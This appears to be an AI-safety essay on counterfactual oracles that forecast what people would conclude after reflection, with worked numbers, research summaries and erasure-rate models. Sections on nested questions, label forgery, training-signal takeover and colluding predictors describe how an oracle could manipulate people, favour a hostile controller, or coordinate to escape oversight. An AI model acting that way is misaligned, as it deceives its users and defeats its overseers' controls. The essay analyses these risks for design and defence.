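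An honest similarity score can also favour hedged or bland text. Suppose the panel's closing statement is equally likely to be about road safety or the survival of small shops. A text that covers both may score better on average than a faithful version of either, though no panel would write it. Bland text can score well because it resembles what many people write. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes language models trained to stand in for members of small British discussion groups in criticising a draft statement of the group's view. One sample critique from a model with 30 billion parameters was "I agree with this." Plenty of real participants would have written that, but the council would learn nothing from it.

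A safer compromise is to give the panel a fixed list of reasons. Each member ticks the ones that mattered, and the oracle forecasts the share of members who tick each reason. A single draw decides whether all the forecasts are hidden together. Each forecast is then a number that a proper scoring rule can score. But a list written in advance can't include a reason that nobody thought of until the fourth week, and that may be the one the council most needed to hear.

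The choice between one person and a panel depends mainly on whose endorsement matters. No panel can settle whether the woman would approve of her own move. For a public question, a panel's vote share is a much less noisy label than one resident's verdict. If 60 per cent of residents would vote yes after the six weeks, and they voted independently, the share in a panel of 300 would typically miss that figure by about 3 percentage points, against 14 for a panel of twelve. But panels do not reduce the total number of people needed. Distinguishing an oracle that answers 0.60 from one that answers 0.55 with reasonable confidence would take about five panels of 300, or about 1,500 separate individuals. Since panel members talk to one another, their votes are not independent, and the scorer would probably learn less from the panels than from the individuals.

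Some members will drop out, so the question has to specify how to count them. Suppose a panel of 300 splits evenly, and 90 per cent of the supporters but only 70 per cent of the opponents stay to the end. The final vote is then 135 to 105, or 56 per cent in favour, and an oracle scored on that vote should forecast 56 per cent. The target becomes E(F | E, C), where C stands for completion. If the clerk instead uses each missing member's last weekly vote, and those members would not have changed their minds, the result is 50 per cent. Counting them as not endorsing the proposal gives 45 per cent. Any of these rules may be reasonable, but a reader who doesn't know which one applies will misread the forecast.

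The same restriction applies to whole episodes. Wei Dai pointed out that an oracle forecasting tomorrow's newspapers cannot warn of a disaster severe enough to destroy the oracle or its scoring system, because no scored episode contains one. Dai added that the lack of a warning might give people a false sense of security. In the woman's case, if the employer withdraws the offer in the second week and the scorer discards the episode, the forecast covers only the months in which the offer stood.

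Reflection may also have no natural end. After six weeks some members will say they need longer, and they may be right. A deadline produces a label but makes the verdict look more settled than it is. The ballot could include "undecided", and the council could ask for forecasts of votes after two, four and six weeks under the same draw. Forecasts of 52, 58 and 59 per cent would suggest that opinion is settling, while 52, 60 and 45 would suggest that the six-week vote depends heavily on when the organisers stop. However, the earlier votes could influence the last one, since people who have committed themselves in week two may be reluctant to change their minds in week six.

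### Can a machine predict what people will conclude?

A well-written question is of little use if the oracle can't predict the answer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this, before current language models, in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018). They collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people. Some questions required a rough estimate, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Others were about whether a politician's statement was true. For the estimates, participants gave a probability within 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds to revise it, then another 180. For the political statements, they could search the web, and the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

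Algorithms then predicted each person's final probability. Always guessing 50 per cent gave a mean squared error of 0.138 on the estimates and 0.137 on the political statements. The best method reduced these to 0.098 and 0.123. It used other people's judgements of the same question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering. Predicting that everyone would give the correct answer with full confidence produced errors of 0.216 and 0.242, far worse than guessing 50 per cent, so knowing the correct answers was not enough to predict what people would conclude.

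Evans and colleagues acknowledged that the dataset had serious limitations. Extra time changed people's judgements less than the researchers had hoped, and they could not rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled, which left little for an algorithm to learn about individuals. The slowest judgements took at most eight minutes and concerned matters of fact, so they are very different from a decision about whether to move made after a month of thought.

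Studies from 2026 come closer, but their results are mostly discouraging. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. With each of six language models, they simulated 498 citizens from the survey records of real respondents, gave them summaries of both sides' arguments, and had them debate in groups of six. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming, among those who chose a side.

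| Stage | Real panel | Six models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0 | 28.7 to 89.0 |
| After the study materials | 59.3 | 34.0 to 63.3 |
| After discussion | 59.2 | 30.6 to 49.1 |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. A guess that the panel would not move from its first survey would have missed the final figure by 2.2 points, while the closest model missed by about 10. The simulated debate also seems to have had little effect on the results. When Jang and colleagues stopped the agents from seeing one another's contributions, the final shares came within 9 points of those from the debates.

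Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compared the size and direction of opinion changes in simulated voters with those of 526 registered voters in America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll. On five questions about the opposing party, the real voters became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Simulated voters running on GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile after reading the briefing. Three other models moved in the right direction but five to seven times as far as the real voters, and a fifth hardly moved. The simulated voters were at a slight disadvantage because they only read a briefing, while the real voters also took part in moderated discussions with people from the other side. GPT-5.1 did better on policy, where it moved in the wrong direction on 12 of 47 questions.

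The evidence on single individuals, as in the woman's case, is no better. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a forum where people post an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. Eight models judged 3,016 pairs of replies, assessing whether each reply had changed the poster's mind; in every pair, one had and one had not. The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. They agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters. They favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, while the posters found new points more persuasive.

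Models do better at predicting which way an experimental change will push people. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), simulated groups discussed foreign-policy problems that human groups had discussed in an earlier experiment. Changing the scenario, for example by describing the same outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved, moved the simulated and human groups in the same direction in five of six comparisons. The simulations predicted the size of the effect less reliably. The council needs to know the level of support, such as whether it would be 40 or 60 per cent, and not just that a frightening briefing would lower it.

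These failures count against simulation more than against prediction. Nearly all of these tests had the model play individual citizens and then combined their answers, whereas an oracle only has to produce a number, by any method. When Jang and colleagues directly asked the six models that had simulated the Korean panel what it had recommended, all six answered correctly. They were presumably remembering the result, so this isn't evidence of forecasting skill, but it does show that a model's role-play can contradict its direct answer. The models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and several were small. Wali and Tayyab recommend calibrating a model on a small real deliberative poll before using it to simulate opinion change. A counterfactual oracle gets some of that calibration automatically, because after every erasure its hidden answer is compared with a real panel's verdict.

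Models are strong at forecasting events, but that is a separate skill. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best models are now about level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Models are also good at predicting brief reactions. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4's simulated answers to 70 survey experiments correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, which equalled or beat human forecasters. But a survey experiment records what people think on the spot, not what they think after weeks of hearing objections and perhaps changing their minds. Event forecasters can also practise on thousands of questions that get resolved in the normal course of events.

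None of the 2026 deliberation studies makes the comparison Christiano proposed between a model and human forecasters. A fair comparison would use a new deliberative poll, so that the result could not be in any model's training data. Before the poll began, the organisers would collect and seal direct forecasts of the final vote from a strong model and from experienced human forecasters. They would also record the panel's first survey as a forecast of no change, which would have been hard to beat in Korea.

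## Keep the unread episodes free of influence

A real panel gives the oracle useful practice only if the hidden answer does not affect the panel's decision. The proof that the oracle does best by reporting the unread baseline depends on the same condition. A leak is any path by which the oracle's answer, or a related one, affects the label in an unread episode. With some leaks, the oracle still reports its true forecast, but for a world in which people did read a prediction. Other leaks restore its incentive to influence people.

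### Asking again after an erasure

The draw hides the answer from the woman with the job offer, but she still wants advice, so she asks a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against this. The first oracle is scored whenever its answer is erased (E₁), even if she then reads the second answer, so it forecasts E(F|E₁). She wants the verdict she would reach after reading neither answer, which is E(F|E₁,E₂), where E₂ is the erasure of the second answer.

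In the earlier example, her chance of approving was 0.45 if she read nothing, 0.40 if she read a forecast of 0.45, and 0.15 if she read a forecast of 0.15. Suppose her chance changes linearly for forecasts between 0.15 and 0.45, the oracles can answer with any number, and each draw hides one answer in ten. If she will ask nobody else, the second oracle answers 0.45. She reads that answer nine times in ten, and when she does, her chance drops to 0.40. The first oracle's best answer is therefore 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.45, or 0.405.

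The error grows if she would ask a third oracle after a second erasure, and so on. The table shows the same calculation for longer chains.

| Repeat questions she would ask | First oracle's best answer | Her chance of approving once she reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

With ten repeats, the forecast is almost self-fulfilling, even though every oracle in the chain was honest and was scored only on hidden answers. If she would keep asking forever, there is no last oracle whose answer determines the earlier ones. Suppose all the oracles give the same answer o, and f(o) is her chance of approving after she reads it. Then o = 0.9 f(o) + 0.1 o, which holds only when o = f(o). Both 0.15 and 0.75 satisfy this, so the erasures do not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts.

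A reader on LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, doubted that asking twice could do any harm. Suppose a man will succeed at something unless he hears that he will fail. The second oracle, which earns a score only if both answers stay hidden, forecasts success. He succeeds whether or not he reads that forecast, so the first oracle forecasts success too. The reasoning is right for this man but fails for the woman, because reading her baseline of 0.45 moves her away from it, and each repeat adds to the shift. The reader also saw little point in asking twice, since anyone who wants fewer blank replies can lower the erasure rate.

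A commenter on Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* suggested that the oracle could assume that all its later answers would be erased too. Armstrong replied that n erasures in a row have a probability of εⁿ and would probably leave the questioner very frustrated. The oracle would base all its answers on this case, he said. At an erasure rate of 10 per cent, five blank replies in a row have a probability of 1 in 100,000, and a questioner who has just received five may not be reflecting in her usual way. Armstrong also preferred a lower erasure rate to repeated questions.

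The remaining option is to ban people from consulting oracles about the question. In Armstrong's example entry for *Contest*, about Google's share price, the programmers promise not to consult any oracle about the price for a month if the draw hides the answer. The council could check a log of queries to see whether its own staff had kept such a promise, but the log would miss the question if the woman put it to a chatbot on her phone.

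### Other people's oracles

She may keep her promise and still hear a forecast if her brother asks his own oracle whether she would come to approve of the move and tells her the answer. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* described the general problem. Several groups build counterfactual oracles to predict the same quantity, each with its own random draw. When the draw hides one group's answer, the public usually still sees the other groups' answers, so each oracle learns from episodes that the other oracles have influenced. The commenter gave the example of rival groups trying to predict the stock market.

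If the woman and her brother use equally good oracles, each with a 10 per cent erasure rate, both oracles settle on a forecast of 0.27. Hearing that forecast from her brother lowers her chance to 0.25, and she hears it 90 per cent of the time, so her overall chance is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.27. Neither oracle gains by discouraging her. Each accurately predicts her chance in a month when she usually hears the other's forecast, but both predictions are 18 points below the 0.45 chance she has when she hears neither.

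The commenter proposed that everyone use the same random number in the same way. A single public draw, made after both oracles have answered, would hide both answers or neither, and the best forecast would return to 0.45. But the operators would have to agree on which questions count as the same, since the brother's wording will differ from hers. They would also have to accept the result even when it hurt them. A newspaper that suppresses its forecast of the panel's vote loses a story that a rival could run by ignoring the draw. Ordinary chatbots would also answer the same question without any erasure.

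Organisers who can't prevent this can at least ask panel members, after the vote, which forecasts they saw. Discarding the votes of members who saw one introduces its own bias. If undecided residents are the most likely to look up a forecast, the remaining votes will come mostly from residents who had already made up their minds.

### Related questions to the same people

A forecast on a different subject can have a similar effect. Suppose the draw has hidden the council's forecast about closing the old centre to private cars, and the panel of 300 has begun its six weeks. In the second week, the council asks whether residents would endorse higher parking charges, reads a forecast of 70 per cent and publishes it. The first forecast is still hidden, but panel members have learned that their neighbours apparently favour discouraging cars, and some may go along with them.

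The rules of *Contest* forbid asking an oracle further questions before its episode ends. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow people to start another oracle as soon as the last one has shut down, which happens immediately if people read the answer. But after an erasure, the episode lasts as long as the reflection, so the council would go six weeks without a forecast on anything related to traffic. It could instead put all its traffic questions under one draw, but it would then get fewer usable answers.

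Either way, somebody has to decide which questions are related. Questions about parking charges obviously are. A forecast that residents would come to distrust the council might influence the vote even more, but a clerk sorting questions by subject would probably let it through. This mistake would take a long time to detect from the votes. Even if members voted independently, reliably detecting a five-point shift would take ten panels of 300, with about 1,500 people who had seen the related forecast and 1,500 who had not.

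Another *Contest* entry avoids part of the problem by keeping forecasts from the people who deliberate. Its example is Ireland's citizens' assembly, in which 99 randomly selected people met regularly and heard from experts and the public on subjects including abortion. The oracle predicts how the assembly will vote if no voter ever sees the prediction. Officials could read the forecasts without affecting the assembly, as long as they kept them secret and did not adjust the briefing or the choice of experts. This doesn't help the woman, because she is both reading the forecast and doing the reflecting.

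### Reflection with the oracle's help

People might reach better conclusions if they could consult the oracle while they reflected. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, based a *Contest* entry on this idea. After an erasure, a person answers the original question but may ask the oracle any other question along the way, under the same erasure rules. An automatic scorer compares the person's answer with the oracle's hidden one. The oracle would learn to predict what a person would conclude with an oracle's help, and those conclusions would improve as its help improved.

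During her month, the woman might ask the oracle what she would miss most about her present city. Wei Dai worried that the oracle might choose its answer to make her final decision easier to predict. If it told her that she would be miserable without her friends, she might decide not to move, and a hidden forecast that she would reject the move would score very well.

Christiano replied that an oracle scored on each question separately gains nothing from this. If it also tried to raise its scores on other questions, it would have just as much incentive to influence people when they asked their questions one after another, so nesting the questions was not the cause. Wei Dai still saw a difference for an oracle that tries to do well on every possible question it might receive. When questions come one after another, manipulation can change which ones arrive but can't improve the score on any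 given one, whereas a manipulative reply to a nested subquestion makes the main question easier to answer. Christiano thought it more useful to ask which kind of system training would produce. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* records that Armstrong awarded him $50 for the critique.

A third commenter gave an extreme case in which the oracle answers every question with a persuasive argument for repeating that same argument as one's own answer. If this persuaded the reader, their answer would match the hidden one at every level and the oracle would get a perfect score. Organisers could check whether the same passage appears in replies to unrelated questions, but this would miss subtler steering.

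Hubinger suggested scoring the oracle only when the draw had also hidden the replies to all the subquestions. No reply could then influence the person, but the person would get no help either. Wei Dai objected that people would have to work through the whole tree of questions by hand. A tree with five subquestions per question and four levels below the original contains 781 questions. At one question a day, one person would need about three years of working days to produce a single label. If each question had its own draw with a 10 per cent chance of erasure, even a tree with only one level of five subquestions would have all six answers hidden just one time in a million.

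Hubinger then proposed compromises, such as making erasure more likely at each level down, or giving much more weight to scores from deeper levels. Wei Dai saw little point in approximating complete erasure when complete erasure was itself impractical. Hubinger also tried subtracting the average penalty on the other questions in the tree from each question's penalty, so that copies of the oracle could not all gain by making the person predictable. But he conceded that this would not change what the oracle learned, because standard training, which adjusts a system in small steps to reduce its penalty, would treat the subtracted amount as a constant.

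When the oracle forecasts what people would endorse on reflection, it is safer to have them reflect without the oracle, as Wei Dai recommended. The oracle then predicts what they would conclude with ordinary resources, which may be less wise than what they would conclude with its help.

### Persuasion by other AI systems

Those ordinary resources now include other AI systems. A chatbot with no connection to the oracle does not give the woman the hidden answer, so the oracle has no added incentive to influence her. The chatbot does change the baseline, which becomes the verdict she would reach after a month of thinking and consulting the chatbot. A chatbot that runs on the same underlying model as the oracle is a more serious problem, because its opinion of the move may closely resemble the hidden forecast. She would then be reading a version of the answer that the draw was supposed to hide.

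*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasive such a conversation can be. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems competed against lay people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win bonuses of £1,000. After coaching, the experts could only tie with an AI restricted to human reply speed and message length. The AI advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. In a test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

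*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) likewise found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. In both projects, however, the researchers arranged the persuasive conversations, which people reflecting at home might never have.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They had registered voters in three US states use a specially built chatbot for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two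 groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions differ), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On support for a payment of $1,500 a month, those effects corresponded to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The covert effect was small partly because the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered the subject. But even among people who received at least one covert argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

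This is less reassuring about panels than about chatbots in general. A resident with six weeks to consider a traffic scheme will probably ask a chatbot about it, and Velez and colleagues note that a chatbot has most opportunity to persuade when users raise the subject themselves. The closest parallel in their study is a test in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version that presented social media favourably shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. If one panel member in five had a conversation as persuasive as those with the favourable version, and all the chatbots argued for the same side, the panel's vote would move by about 4 points, which is more than the 3 points by which a panel of 300 typically misses residents' true level of support by chance.

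Conversations with AI can also make people less sure of their views without reversing them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that personalised conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days. It found no sign that AI could strengthen beliefs in the same way. On a six-week panel, a conversation in the fourth week could therefore still be increasing the number of "undecided" votes on the last day.

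Panel members couldn't be relied on to report this influence. In the study by Velez and colleagues, people who had used the covert chatbot rated it only 0.13 points higher, on a five-point scale, for "trying to persuade" them. The researchers think outside auditors would do better by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers had become more political. The council could ban AI for the six weeks, but it can't enforce a ban in people's homes. It could also give every member the same assistant, keep its version fixed and record the conversations. That would make the influence visible and uniform, though the panel's verdict would still partly reflect how that assistant presents the arguments. If the council expects residents to use chatbots anyway, it may prefer to say so in the question and accept a forecast of what residents would conclude with chatbots'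 help.

### Who controls the label

The oracle predicts the recorded result, so a dishonest clerk who changes the count also changes the oracle's best answer. The discussion in *Contest* turned to a much more powerful forger.

One entrant proposed that, after an erasure, people should wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves. The oracle would predict that message. The same entrant also identified a risk. Suppose an erasure happens on Monday, and on Thursday a hostile AI takes control and writes the message in people's place. An accurate oracle would predict the hostile AI's message, even if the oracle itself had no bad intentions. People who read that prediction may follow instructions that bring the hostile AI into existence sooner.

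Wei Dai pointed out that this works only if the hostile AI is willing to go to some trouble in its own world to gain influence in a world where people read the answer, which from its point of view never happened. Not every decision-maker would think that worthwhile.

If people kept using oracles after an erasure, a hostile message could start long after the first oracle's deadline and pass back to it week by week, because each oracle would be predicting messages written by people who had read another oracle's predictions. The entrant first suggested using only short-range oracles whose periods never overlap, but this would need worldwide coordination. Another participant replied that an erasure gives people a chance to stop the chain. The entrant then agreed that it would be enough to stop using oracles for N days whenever the draw hid the answer of an oracle with an N-day range, with "erasure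 insurance" to compensate clients for the wait. The pause breaks the chain, but it doesn't help if the hostile AI arises during those N days without any oracle's help.

How much this matters depends on the form of the answer. A predicted message, or a panel's predicted statement of reasons, has room for instructions, while a vote share in whole percentages has only 101 possible values. A forger could still distort the forecast vote share, but the distortion is limited by the probability of forgery. If there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody will replace a 60 per cent vote with 100, the best forecast rises only to 60.8.

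Wei Dai lists two related worries in *Counterfactual Oracles*. In one, the oracle expects a hostile agent, such as a future AI or an existing unfriendly government, to take control of its training signal, so it gives answers that benefit that agent at the expense of its users. Paper ballots and independent recounts would make the signal harder to take over, unless the agent also appointed the people doing the recount. A separate alarm could also close the episode without a score at the first sign of a takeover, if it worked faster than the takeover. The oracle would then gain nothing by predicting what the agent would record.

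The other worry is much more speculative. The oracle might come to believe, perhaps correctly, that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will change the training signal at a particular moment. It can't tell the simulated world from the real one, so at that moment it would give the operators' preferred answer in both. Recounts wouldn't help, because nobody has tampered with the real ballots. People would learn from the next real label that the answer was wrong, but they might already have acted on it.

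Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the scorer is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so the score is never completely independent of what the oracle does. If the only defence is to make the scorer hard to tamper with, designers are back to building a strong enough box. Wei Dai answered that storing the hidden answer in memory and comparing it with the label by a simple formula should make tampering much less likely than having people produce the label after seeing the answer. That seems right, but it protects only the last step, not the six weeks the panel spends outside the machine.

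### Why longer reflection is more exposed

Each extra week gives outside forecasts, chatbots and forgers another chance to affect the label. Suppose something has a 1 per cent chance of spoiling it each week. The total chance is then 1 per cent for a week of reflection, about 6 per cent for six weeks and 41 per cent for a year. The chance is presumably much lower for a hostile AI and much higher for a forecast in the local newspaper, but both rise with time.

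The experiment by Velez and colleagues shows this kind of growth. After five weeks, the covert chatbot had raised basic income with a third of its users, and after eight weeks with 60 per cent. Part of the increase came from an economics news story and suggested topics that the researchers had added to encourage such conversations. They estimate that reaching 60 per cent without these additions would have taken 11 more weeks. Weekly surveys gave no clear evidence that the effect on attitudes grew over time, so greater exposure may not cause a proportionally larger error.

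This is especially hard to manage for forecasts of reflective endorsement. A designer worried about leaks can ask for a share price an hour from now instead of a week from now, but a panel that votes after an hour has hardly reflected. More time presumably improves the panel's verdict, but every added week makes it less certain that the verdict is free of outside influence.

### Imagined erasures and colluding predictors

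One way to avoid the wait is to have the oracle assume the erasure, without anyone carrying it out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Users could ask it how probable an event is if its answer has no effect, for instance because somebody deletes it immediately. Since the deletion would be hypothetical, there would be no panel vote to interfere with.

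Bengio and colleagues identify a difficulty with questions about the probability of A given B, which is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If the system's data rule out B, this is zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the training objective. The system could then give whichever answer pushed events in a particular direction. Using a real random draw to decide when to erase answers avoids the difficulty, because erasures do sometimes happen. They also suggest running a second copy of the system to judge whether showing people the first copy's answer would cause harm.

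A critic of the paper objected that these questions stop working if predictors collude. Suppose each of two predictors assumes that somebody will delete its own answer but that people will read the other's. Neither could gain from its own answer, but both would gain if each answer contained a plan that led people to build something that rewarded the other predictor. They might not even need to communicate. A commenter on *Oracle paper* described an oracle that reasons that similar oracles in the same position will probably answer as it does. If it gave a manipulative answer, that would be evidence that the others had too, and that one of them might be about to set it free. The proof about the unread baseline does not cover this, because it deals only with what an answer causes.

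The natural remedy is for every predictor to assume that all the predictors' answers will be deleted, just as a shared draw would hide them all in a real scheme. This depends on each predictor believing that the rule covers every other predictor. A predictor that suspects some are not covered may still answer in the hope that they will help it. Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the predictor as a check, but that copy is also the most similar partner the first could have.

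They argue in defence that a system trained to explain data is unlikely to develop hidden goals. Its training favours short explanations, and ten extra bits of hidden instructions would make an explanation 1,024 times less probable at the outset. That makes a colluding predictor less likely, but doesn't restrain one that training has produced. Neither the objection nor the defence is supported by an experiment. If a council asks only for a vote share, two colluding oracles at least have very little space to write a plan.

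## Choose how often to erase and count what is lost

Every real erasure deprives someone of a forecast they wanted. The woman with the job offer has to spend a month reflecting without it, and the scorer has to wait for her verdict. A low erasure rate makes these losses less frequent, but it leaves the oracle with few labels to learn from and its owners with few chances to check its accuracy. The proof that the oracle does best by reporting the unread baseline holds for every erasure rate above zero, so it doesn't help anyone choose one.

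### A simple model of the erasure rate

Suppose an advice service puts the woman's question to an oracle for n clients, each with a different job offer. The draw hides about εn of the answers, which gives the service εn labels, and the remaining clients read their forecasts. A perfect forecast is worth v to the client who reads it. An imperfect one is worth less, and the loss shrinks in proportion to the number of labels, so it is k/(εn), where k reflects how much practice the oracle needs. Each reflection costs c, which covers an interviewer's time and whatever the service pays the client to go through with it. The net value is

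n(1 − ε)(v − k/(εn)) − εnc

This model is an invented illustration, and so are the numbers that follow. Multiplying it out gives

nv + k − εn(v + c) − k/ε

Only the last two terms depend on the erasure rate. The first of them is the cost of hidden answers and their reflections, which rises with the rate. The second comes from inaccurate forecasts and falls with it. Their product is the same at every rate, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

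ε* = √(k / (n(v + c)))

With 1,000 clients, v = 1, c = 3 and k = 10, the best rate is √(10/4,000), or 5 per cent.

| Erasure rate | Labels | Value of each read forecast | Value of all read forecasts | Cost of reflections | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | −30 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.80 | 760 | 150 | 610 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.95 | 760 | 600 | 160 |

At 1 per cent, the oracle gets so little practice that its forecasts are worthless, and the service has paid for ten reflections without any benefit. At 5 and 20 per cent, the forecasts that clients read have the same total value, because the extra accuracy at 20 per cent exactly offsets the loss from 150 more clients receiving no forecast. The two rates therefore differ in net value only by the cost of the extra reflections.

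Perfect forecasts for everyone, with nothing deducted for reflections, would be worth 1,000. At the best erasure rate, the service loses 390 of this. Hidden answers account for only 50 of the loss, reflections for 150 and inaccuracy for 190. The share of predictions that the scheme gives up, 5 per cent, is therefore a poor measure of the value lost.

Four times as many clients would halve the best erasure rate and double the number of labels. With 100,000 clients, the best rate is 0.5 per cent, and the service keeps 96 per cent of the ideal value. With fewer than 140 clients, the service loses money at every rate.

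The cost of reflection matters as much. If c rises to 39, the best rate for 1,000 clients drops to about 1.6 per cent, which yields 16 labels. The read forecasts are then worth 362 in total and the reflections cost 617, so the service loses 255 even at the best rate. It should use a design that hides no answers, or do without the oracle. The scheme breaks even when a reflection costs about 24.5 times as much as a perfect forecast is worth.

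A cost of 39 is plausible for the city council. A panel of 300 residents who meet on six Saturdays uses 1,800 person-days to produce one label. Even with 1,000 such questions, a perfect forecast would have to be worth about 73 person-days for the council to break even. If each panel voted on ten proposals, the cost per label would fall from 39 to 3.9 and the calculated net value would rise back to 567. That figure is too high, because the oracle learns less from ten votes by the same people than from ten votes by different panels.

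Christiano's proposal for overseeing machines shows that a very low consultation rate can preserve most of the value when there are many decisions. Suppose the machines make ten million decisions, and each consultation with a person takes away 10,000 times the value that a perfectly predicted judgement adds. With k still at 10, the best rate is almost exactly the 0.001 per cent he suggested, which gives 100 consultations and preserves about 80 per cent of the ideal value. A council that asks one question a week has far fewer decisions over which to spread the loss from consultations.

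### When the oracle already knows a lot

The formula assumes that the oracle starts untrained, since the loss becomes infinite as the number of labels approaches zero. A modern language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about how people think, so it will need fewer labels. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano expected a sophisticated learner to need few labels, because it could learn most of what it needed from unlabelled data. He concluded that a shortage of labels was unlikely to be a decisive obstacle.

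Suppose the oracle's existing knowledge is equivalent to 50 labels, so that the loss becomes k/(εn + 50). With c back at 3, the best rate falls to about 0.1 per cent, or one erasure in 1,000 questions. The net value at that rate is about 800, and the formula gives about the same value with no erasures at all, so better accuracy justifies hardly any erasures.

But the formula counts only the value of labels for training. With no erasures, the oracle never earns a score for an honest answer, and its owners never find out whether its answers are honest. One erasure in 1,000 preserves the incentive for honesty in theory but gives the owners almost nothing to check. Keeping the rate at 5 per cent gives them 50 labels to check but lowers the net value by about 95, to 705. For a capable oracle, the rate should probably depend on how much checking its owners want.

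### Checking an oracle with fifty labels

Fifty labels allow only a rough check of the forecasts. If the oracle's hidden forecasts average 60 per cent and 27 of the 50 clients, or 54 per cent, approve of their moves, the gap is six percentage points. Chance alone would typically move that share by about seven points (the standard error, √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.07), so the gap could easily be luck.

The owners would also want to know whether the oracle is reliable when it is confident. If they sort the forecasts into five bands with ten labels in each, the standard error within a band can be as high as 0.16. Reducing the overall standard error to 0.02 would take about 600 labels, which means 12,000 questions at an erasure rate of 5 per cent.

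Labels can also arrive in batches, because one draw has to cover all related questions. Suppose 1,000 questions fall into 20 groups of 50, and each group has a 5 per cent chance of erasure. The service still gets 50 labels on average, but the chance that no group is erased is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. In that case the oracle receives no score, and its owners learn nothing. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent would take an erasure rate of about 14 per cent.

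The service could instead collect the answers for all 20 groups and then pick exactly one group to erase. Each group would still have a 5 per cent chance of erasure, and the service would be certain to get 50 labels. But it would have to hold back every answer until the oracle had finished all the groups. If it released each group's answers as they came in, an oracle with information about an erasure could infer that none of its later answers would be scored.

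### Waiting for a verdict

Suppose the council asks one question a week and the reflection procedure takes two years. No score can arrive for the first two years. In that time the oracle answers 104 questions, and the draw hides about five of the answers. After that, a score arrives every 20 weeks on average. The council needs about 19 years of questions to expect 50 erasures, and the last panel needs two more years to finish. By then, the earliest labels would describe people who had reflected two decades earlier on different problems, with different information.

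Shortening the reflection to six weeks would reduce the wait from 21 years to 19, so most of the delay comes from asking so few questions. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes a project with the same two-year wait for outcomes but many more predictions. Every morning, a hospital system in Amsterdam calculates the risk that each of that day's heart outpatients will have an unplanned hospital admission or die within two years. Doctors do not use the results. The first complete set of outcomes will arrive after two years, and the researchers can then expect new ones every working day.

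The council could also get earlier feedback by scoring forecasts of an earlier outcome. *AI as an intervention* recommends this for medical trials, provided that the earlier outcome correlates with the one that matters. The council could end the panel's reflection after six weeks and score forecasts of its vote at that point. The oracle would then learn to predict something close to first impressions, and the council would need at least a few full-length reflections to find out whether the early votes resemble the final verdicts.

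### A question that matters once

An advice service can average its losses over 1,000 clients, but the woman has only one job offer. She has a one-in-twenty chance of getting no forecast, and if that happens, asking a second oracle would spoil the label for the first. If her question is worth 200 ordinary ones, erasure loses the equivalent of 10 ordinary questions on average, but she will lose either nothing or all 200.

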